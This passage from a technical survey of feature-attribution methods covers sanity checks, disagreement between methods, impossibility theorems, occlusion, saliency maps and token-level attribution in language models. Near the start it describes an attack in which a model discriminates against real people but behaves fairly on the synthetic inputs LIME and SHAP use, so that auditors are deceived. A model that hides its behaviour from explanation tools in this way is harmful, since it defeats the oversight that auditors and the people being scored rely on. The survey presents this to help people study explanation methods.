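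Failing a weight-randomisation test may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the data. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a useful attribution had to highlight that one. Both plain derivatives and guided backpropagation passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

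Neither test addresses deliberate deception. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack that Slack and colleagues devised against LIME and SHAP. The model discriminates against real people but not on the artificial inputs that these methods create, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination. A one-at-a-time sweep also relies on artificial inputs, so a lender could presumably deceive an auditor who used a sweep with a similar attack.

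### How often methods disagree

When methods rank the inputs differently, an analyst may have to choose among them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists and found that 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and ignored the numerical values, which are not comparable between methods.

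Krishna and colleagues measured how much six methods disagreed: LIME, a version of SHAP, plain derivatives, input times derivative, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the derivatives over noisy copies of a case. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven inputs and labeled each as at high or low risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on this dataset, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, meaning that the inputs one method ranked high tended to be those the other ranked low.

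Plain derivatives agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and input times derivative agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures how fast the output changes with an input, while the second multiplies that rate by the input's value or its distance from a baseline. An input at its baseline can therefore correctly get the highest score from the first pair and zero from the second.

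Krishna and colleagues found similar or stronger disagreement between methods in neural networks compared with logistic regression, and suggested that complex models are harder for each method to describe correctly. Sarpong and Commey argue that many comparisons involve methods that compute different quantities, so their rankings should not be expected to agree. This explanation is more convincing for the derivative methods, because a slope and a slope times a value can rank inputs differently even in a simple weighted sum. Sarpong and Commey advise checking first that the methods explain the same output, treat missing inputs alike, use the same baseline and have run for long enough. Only disagreement that remains after these checks needs another explanation.

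When explanations conflict, people rarely choose between them systematically. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network so that explanation methods agree on it. This may produce a network that is easier to explain, but it does not show which method was right about the original network, and two methods can agree when both are wrong.

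### What an attribution cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some questions a whole class of methods can guarantee nothing better than guessing. The questions concern a network's behaviour near a given case, such as whether slightly more income would raise or lower an applicant's score. The theorem applies to methods with two properties:

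- The method is complete, so that the attributions add up to the output for the case minus the average output at the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also requires the baseline to include values of the input outside the neighbourhood in question, which it nearly always does. Finally, the class of possible models must contain functions that behave in any chosen way near the case and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition if the chosen behaviour is also piecewise linear.

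Two simple networks show why the result holds. Suppose income runs from 0 to 1, the applicant has an income of 0.5, and the baseline is 0. Both networks use only income:

- In network A, the score is always 0.6 times income.
- In network B, the score rises from 0 to 0.4 as income goes from 0 to 0.4, and then falls by 0.1 for every further 0.1 of income.

Networks A and B both give a score of 0 at the baseline and 0.3 for the applicant, so any complete method gives income an attribution of 0.3 in both. More income would help the applicant in A and hurt in B, but you cannot tell from the attribution which one the applicant faces. Bilodeau and colleagues can combine any attribution with any behaviour near the case by adjusting the function far from it. The argument extends by linearity to models with many inputs.

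The conclusion concerns a test in which an analyst reads the attribution and decides whether the output rises or falls with the input. The lowest probability of a correct answer over all networks where it rises, plus the lowest over all networks where it falls, cannot exceed 1, which is the sum a coin flip achieves.

This guarantee concerns the worst case, which trained networks need not be, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. To find the correct answer for a case, they moved one input up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and recorded the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost all the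 experiments. Plain derivatives, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on the tables, but there was no way to predict when.

The theorem does not cover plain derivatives, because they are not complete. In the example, the derivative is 0.6 for network A and −1 for network B, which gives the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the derivative always detects whether the output is sensitive to an input if the changes are small enough. How small the changes must be depends on the function, and the derivative can still be misleading about larger ones.

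The theorem doesn't cover error shares either, because they add up to one instead of to a difference in output, and they depend on a target, which the theorem's attributions do not. But error shares are still no better than guessing for this question. If the applicant's target is 0.3, both networks fit the case perfectly and income's error term is zero in both. If the target is 0.2, the terms are 0.06 and −0.1, but taking absolute values removes the sign, and income's share is 100 per cent in both networks.

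Bilodeau and colleagues respond to their own theorem by recommending that analysts define the task exactly, then run the network on the inputs that matter for it. They did this in their experiments, where they judged every other method against a small one-at-a-time sweep around the case. They also calculate how many runs it takes to find a hidden effect. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the analyst wants to detect a change of 0.01 caused by moving one input by up to 0.05. By their formula, each random run has a 40 per cent chance of success, so five runs find the effect 92 per cent of the time. If ten inputs may have to change together, the search takes roughly 20,000 runs.

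Scoring groups of inputs avoids some of the difficulty. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and that scores for groups can succeed.

Correlation also limits how stable a ranking can be. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are collinear, meaning that one is close to a weighted sum of others. "Complete" is best read here as putting every pair of inputs in order, unlike its meaning above. The earlier network with two identical inputs shows the conflict, because its random starting weights decided which input got the larger weight. If retraining changes which weight is larger, a faithful ranking must reverse, and a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the networks. Calling the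 inputs tied avoids both problems but leaves the ranking incomplete.

### Stating the assumptions

Since so much depends on choices that readers cannot see in a ranking, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that explain single predictions by attribution. They offer it as a proposal, not an established standard. A study should state:

1. the model and the exact output it explains
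2. what counts as an input, and whether the scores are signed, absolute or normalised
3. the baseline
4. how the method fills in missing inputs or perturbs a case
5. the path or sampling scheme
6. which formal properties, such as completeness, the method has
7. the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the uncertainty
8. the result of at least one randomisation test
9. a measure of how well the attribution matches the model, and one of its stability
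10. the known weaknesses that apply to the data at hand, such as correlated inputs.

Bigus's procedures rank inputs for a whole dataset, so some items need adapting. A report of a sweep would give the reference point, the range of each input and how the analyst reduced each curve to a score. A report of error shares would give the error function, the units of the inputs, whether the terms were absolute or squared, and whether the analyst summed them during training or afterwards.

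## When the inputs are pixels or words

Income and water depth suit a ranking because each has its own meaning and an analyst can raise or lower it. Image networks and language models take different kinds of input. Many standard image networks take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 inputs. A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

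A single pixel rarely matters by itself. Suppose a network looks for a bright square of 16 by 16 pixels and computes the score

min(1, 0.02 × total brightness)

where each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 1 and min picks the smaller of two numbers. If all 256 pixels are fully bright, 0.02 times the total is 5.12 and the score is 1. Blackening one pixel lowers 5.12 to 5.10, so the score stays at 1, and the derivative is zero at every pixel. Blackening the whole square lowers the score to 0. A ranking of single pixels would find nothing important in a square that determines the entire score.

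A small change to a token has no obvious meaning. The program stores each token as its position in a long vocabulary list, so raising position 5,000 by ten per cent gives position 5,500, which is an unrelated word. An analyst can instead delete the token, replace it, or change its embedding, which is the list of numbers, often several thousand, that the model looks up for the token and uses in its calculations.

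### Covering part of a picture

Occlusion treats a patch of the picture as one input. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for image networks in work published in 2014. The analyst covers a patch with a plain colour, runs the network, and records how far the score for the class in question falls:

effect of a patch = score for the full picture − score with the patch covered

Repeating this across the picture gives a map of the patches that matter. This is a one-at-a-time sweep in which the uncovered picture is the reference point and each patch is either visible or covered.

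Smaller patches locate an effect more exactly but are more likely to miss it, as single pixels did above. Larger patches may cover the object and its surroundings together. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels without overlap divide the picture into 196 squares and take 197 runs, including one for the full picture. Moving the patch one pixel at a time gives a finer map but takes 43,681 positions.

The colour of the covering patch also affects the result. A grey patch on a grey road hides almost nothing, and the network may mistake a black patch on snow for an object. Sarpong and Commey list occlusion among the methods whose results depend on how the analyst perturbs the input. A second problem is that if a picture shows two dogs, covering either one may leave the score for "dog" unchanged. Methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, reduce this second problem by covering many random combinations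 of regions.

### One derivative for every pixel

A saliency map, described by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman in a 2014 paper, shows the derivative of the network's output with respect to each pixel. For a 224 × 224 colour image, one backward pass gives all 150,528 derivatives, three per pixel, and the analyst usually keeps the largest absolute value for each pixel. Darkening each pixel separately would take 50,176 runs of the network.

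The maps tend to look grainy, with neighbouring pixels getting very different values. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that traced much of this noise to two common steps in image networks. One keeps only the largest value in each small block, and the other skips positions. Either step can send a large derivative to one pixel and little or nothing to the pixel beside it, even though both pixels show the same part of the object.

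Two remedies already described are to average the derivatives over noisy copies of the picture (SmoothGrad) or along a path from a baseline (integrated gradients). *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares both with the plain derivative on 565 photographs from 50 classes. It uses two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that reads a picture as a sequence of patches. Three of its scores measure different things:

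- Localisation is the share of the map's total absolute value that falls inside a hand-drawn outline of the object. Higher is better.
- Pixel flipping replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the picture's average colour, step by step, and records the network's raw score for the class. The figure is roughly the average raw score while the first fifth of the pixels disappears. Lower is better, because removing important pixels should reduce the score quickly.
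- Noise sensitivity is the largest relative change in the map when the program adds random noise to the picture, over 50 tries. Lower is better.

| Network | Method | Localisation | Pixel flipping | Noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Plain derivative | 0.522 | 10.96 | 1.21 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.533 | 9.24 | 0.64 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.550 | 11.89 | 1.13 |
| ResNet-50 | Plain derivative | 0.481 | 5.91 | 1.45 |
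| | SmoothGrad | 0.549 | 5.17 | 0.74 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.510 | 5.83 | 1.20 |
| ViT-B/16 | Plain derivative | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.29 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.60 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.458 | 7.93 | 1.09 |

The pixel-flipping figures are comparable only within a network, because raw scores have a different scale in each. SmoothGrad improved on the plain derivative in every comparison. Integrated gradients had the best localisation of the three methods on VGG-16, but did worse than the plain derivative at pixel flipping on that network. In every other comparison, it improved on the plain derivative by less than SmoothGrad did. One likely reason for the poor pixel-flipping result is the black baseline, which gives black pixels no credit even when the network uses them. SmoothGrad needed 50 noisy copies of each picture, which took 1.12 seconds on ViT-B/16, compared with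 0.02 seconds for a single derivative.

Localisation measures how well a map matches a person's outline of the object, even when the network relies on something outside that outline. If a network recognises boats partly by the water around them, a map that correctly marks the water loses points. Yavari and colleagues found that one kind of score can improve without the other. They tuned their own attribution method for each picture to raise its insertion score, which measures how quickly the network's confidence recovers as pixels are returned to an empty picture, starting with the highest-ranked. Insertion improved on all five networks they tested, but localisation improved in only three of ten comparisons.

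Pixel flipping tests the network on half-erased pictures unlike any in its training data. A score may fall because the picture looks strange rather than because the missing pixels were important, so Yavari and colleagues treat their own removal test as secondary.

The choice of unit, such as a pixel or a region, can also distort a method's score. *Playing the Network Backward* also checks how often the highest-ranked pixel lies on the object. On ViT-B/16, the plain derivative succeeded on 36 per cent of the pictures, SmoothGrad on 71 per cent and KernelSHAP on 96 per cent. But KernelSHAP scored about 80 regions per picture, giving every pixel in a region the same value, and the test counted a success if any pixel in the top region lay on the object. When the benchmark drew a single pixel from that region instead, KernelSHAP no longer had the highest success rate.

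### Deleting or replacing a word

The language-model equivalent of occlusion is to remove one token, run the model again on the same answer, and record how much the answer's probability falls. There are several ways to remove a token. Deleting it shifts every later token one position earlier. Setting its embedding to zero keeps the positions but gives the model an input that stands for no word. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) replaces it with the padding token, which is normally used to make texts the same length.

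All of these can produce text that nobody would write. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, replace the token with every entry in the vocabulary instead and weight each replacement by how likely the model finds it in that place. The token's score is

ln [probability of the answer with the original token / weighted average probability over the replacements]

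A positive score means that the original token made the answer more likely than a typical replacement would have. Computing the score exactly takes many runs, because the formula covers tens of thousands of vocabulary entries for every token in the prompt.

They tested the method on seven prompts and eight small models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. In one prompt, a short text about the Cassini space probe began with the label "Passage", which the models split into two tokens. For one Llama model, the second token, "age", had a negative score, and the model favoured "entence" in its place. Changing the label to "Sentence" turned a garbled answer into a coherent one. Seven prompts are too few to show how often this works, but the example shows that a score can point to a useful edit.

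Repetition is a problem for all single-token methods. Take the review "The film was dull and boring", and suppose a model's score for a negative review is

min(1, d + b)

where d is 1 if "dull" is present and 0 if not, and b does the same for "boring". With both words, the score is 1. Deleting "dull" leaves it at 1, and so does deleting "boring", so both words get an effect of zero. Deleting both lowers the score to 0.

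Averaging over replacements may not help. In "The film was dull and boring", the other words already suggest a negative word, so the likely replacements for "dull" would give much the same output. Shilpika and colleagues found that, in most of their models, tokens with scores near zero were usually ones that the model could predict from the rest of the text.

Derivatives fail here as well. If d and b can vary smoothly, the score's derivatives with respect to both are zero at d = b = 1. Integrated gradients from a baseline with neither word assign a half to each, which adds up to the correct total. Deleting words in pairs would also reveal the effect, but a text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs.

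### Derivatives of an embedding

To use derivatives, the analyst runs the backward pass as far as the embeddings. This gives one derivative for each number in each token's embedding, and the analyst must reduce these to a single score per token. One way is to add up their absolute values, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) does for one of the methods it compares. Another is to multiply each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and add up the products, keeping their signs. This sum estimates how much the output would fall if the whole embedding were set to zero.

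The two can rank tokens differently. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers:

| Token | Embedding | Derivatives | Sum of absolute derivatives | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, −1 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Token A ranks first by absolute derivative but second to token B by product. A small change to A's embedding could move the output more than an equally small change to B's, but by the product estimate, removing B would move it more than removing A. Neither number measures the effect of replacing one word with another, because the points near an embedding do not correspond to any word.

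Derivatives are faster to compute than deletions. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, deletion takes 10,001 runs. The derivatives for every token take one run and one backward pass, and a backward pass takes about as long as two runs. The gap narrows if the analyst wants a separate ranking for each token in a 500-token answer. Deletion still takes 10,001 runs, because each run with a shortened prompt gives the new probability of every answer token, but derivatives now take 500 backward passes. They are then about ten times faster to compute, instead of several thousand times.

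*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are needed to approximate all the single-deletion effects together, and lists earlier ways to save work. One is to reuse stored results. Most language models compute each position only from that position and earlier ones, so deleting a token changes nothing before it, and reuse saves about half the work on average. Another is to test large blocks of text first, then test smaller parts of the important ones. Testing whole blocks also detects the importance of information repeated within a block, but not of information repeated across blocks.

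Deletion also works when a company does not release its model's weights, as long as the analyst can get the probability of the answer.

### Raw score, probability or loss

An image classifier or language model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every class or token it could choose. The softmax function then turns the raw scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

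The analyst can measure an input's effect on the raw score of the chosen token c, its probability p_c, or the loss, −ln p_c. Language models are trained on this loss with the actual next token in a text as the target, but attribution usually uses the token the model produced.

The derivative of the loss with respect to an input x_i is

∂L/∂x_i = (p_1 − t_1)·∂z_1/∂x_i + (p_2 − t_2)·∂z_2/∂x_i + …

where t is 1 for the produced token and 0 for all others. Each bracket is an output minus its target. This is the same formula as for Bigus's input error terms in a network with several outputs, and the brackets are the residuals. When the model is nearly certain of its token, p is close to 1 for that token and close to 0 for the rest, so every residual is close to zero and the derivatives shrink with them.

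With only two possible tokens, the residuals combine into one factor. If an input changes the gap between the two raw scores at a rate of 2, the derivatives have the sizes shown in the table.

| Probability of the produced token | Derivative of the raw gap | Derivative of the probability | Derivative of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
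| 0.999 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

As with Bigus's error terms, the factor does not change the order of the inputs within a single prediction, but it distorts totals over a whole answer. The least certain predictions dominate these totals, as the worst predictions did in Bigus's procedure. Suppose the model answers a question about Cassini with "It was 1997", and is 99.9 per cent sure of "1997" but only 50 per cent sure of starting with "It". If one prompt word affects the choice of "1997" and another affects the choice of "It" at the same rate, the second gets 500 times the score of the first. The ranking then mostly explains the opening word, although the reader wanted to know about the date.

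Raw scores avoid this, which is why *Playing the Network Backward* uses them in its removal tests. But if a word raises the raw scores of "yes" and "no" by the same amount, the raw score of "yes" has a large derivative even though the probabilities don't change. The gap between the raw scores of the chosen token and a specific alternative avoids both problems, provided there is an obvious alternative.

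The choice of output also affects deletion. Suppose a model adds up the evidence from "dull" and "boring" instead of capping it, so that each word contributes 3 to the gap between "negative" and "positive". With both words, the gap is 6 and the probability of "negative" is 0.998. With one word, the gap is 3 and the probability is 0.953. With neither, the gap is 0 and the probability is 0.5. Deleting one word halves the gap but causes less than a tenth of the fall in probability that deleting both causes. The words look redundant here only because the softmax has levelled off. In the earlier example, the levelling happened inside the model, so no choice of output would have corrected it.

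Studies differ in what they measure. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* differentiates the log-probability of the generated text, while *GrAInS* (2025) allows either the raw score or the loss. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* uses the answer's raw score for integrated gradients but the model's confidence for deletion. If those two methods disagree, it may be partly because they explain different quantities.

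### Tests on large language models

Any ranking of tokens should at least do better than random numbers. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with five datasets of film reviews, questions and open-ended writing tasks. Their test zeroes out embeddings at random, with chances that depend on the tokens' scores, and measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token move. The probabilities should move little in the version where high-scoring tokens are more likely to be kept, and a lot in the version where they are more likely to be zeroed out.

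An earlier form of this test had a serious flaw, because methods with higher average scores kept more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and plain derivatives about 21, and the random scores did better, at 0.132 to 0.087. Huang and Chan adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same share of words, and averaged the results over shares from 5 to 95 per cent.

With this correction, all the methods beat random scores at choosing which tokens to keep. Averaged over the datasets, plain derivatives scored 0.500 on one model and 0.467 on the other, compared with 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. The results for removing tokens were much weaker. Plain derivatives beat random scores on one model (0.878 to 0.779) but were no better than chance on the other (0.490 to 0.499). Value zeroing, which blanks out one token's representation at a time and is the closest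 of these methods to deletion, was slightly below random on the first model (0.766) and slightly above it on the second (0.516).

Huang and Chan also found that the methods outperformed random scores only when more than half of the words remained. They could not tell whether the models need that much context to do the task at all or the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. The second would be a serious problem for anyone who reads only the top of a ranking.

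Whether integrated gradients improve on a single derivative depends on the test. In Huang and Chan's experiments they scored about the same as embedding times derivative on both models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which masks the top-ranked tokens of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, found a large difference. It subtracts a disruption score, for which lower is better, from a recovery score, for which higher is better:

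| Task | Embedding times derivative | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 8.7 | 14.6 |
| Answering questions about a text | 29.2 | 61.6 |
| Judging film reviews | 1.7 | 11.1 |

Both methods did best on questions about a text, where the answer often depends on a few words. Their disruption scores were above 80 on film reviews and 34 or less on the other tasks. Reviews often express the same opinion many times, so the model's prediction probably stays the same when some of the words are masked. Huang and Chan used 16 points on the path for integrated gradients, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient. This may have made the method do worse in their test.

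A more direct check is to compare each token's attribution with the measured effect of changing that token. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) did this with integrated gradients on Gemma-4-E4B-it and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. On ten randomly chosen examples, the correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The explanation suggested in the paper is that most tokens have attributions so small that noise determines their order. If so, the method may correctly identify a few influential tokens, but its ranking of the others is unreliable.

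Deletion tests and derivatives can also miss an input's influence when a model writes out its reasoning. Suppose a prompt says that Ann has 12 boxes of 3 pens and finds 4 more pens, and the model writes "12 × 3 = 36, and 36 + 4 = 40". If the analyst deletes "12" from the prompt but keeps the model's text up to the final answer, the 36 is still there and the model still writes 40. The deletion test then shows no effect from "12", and a derivative that treats the written steps as fixed inputs misses the same influence.

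*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by linking the attributions of successive steps, so that credit can pass from the answer through the 36 to the 12. The paper tested this by deleting whole sentences in order of importance and recording how quickly the probability of the original output fell. With Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 8 billion parameters and 500 examples, adding the links improved all five attribution methods tested, in all 40 comparisons. The average gain was 11 per cent overall and 16 per cent on mathematics problems.
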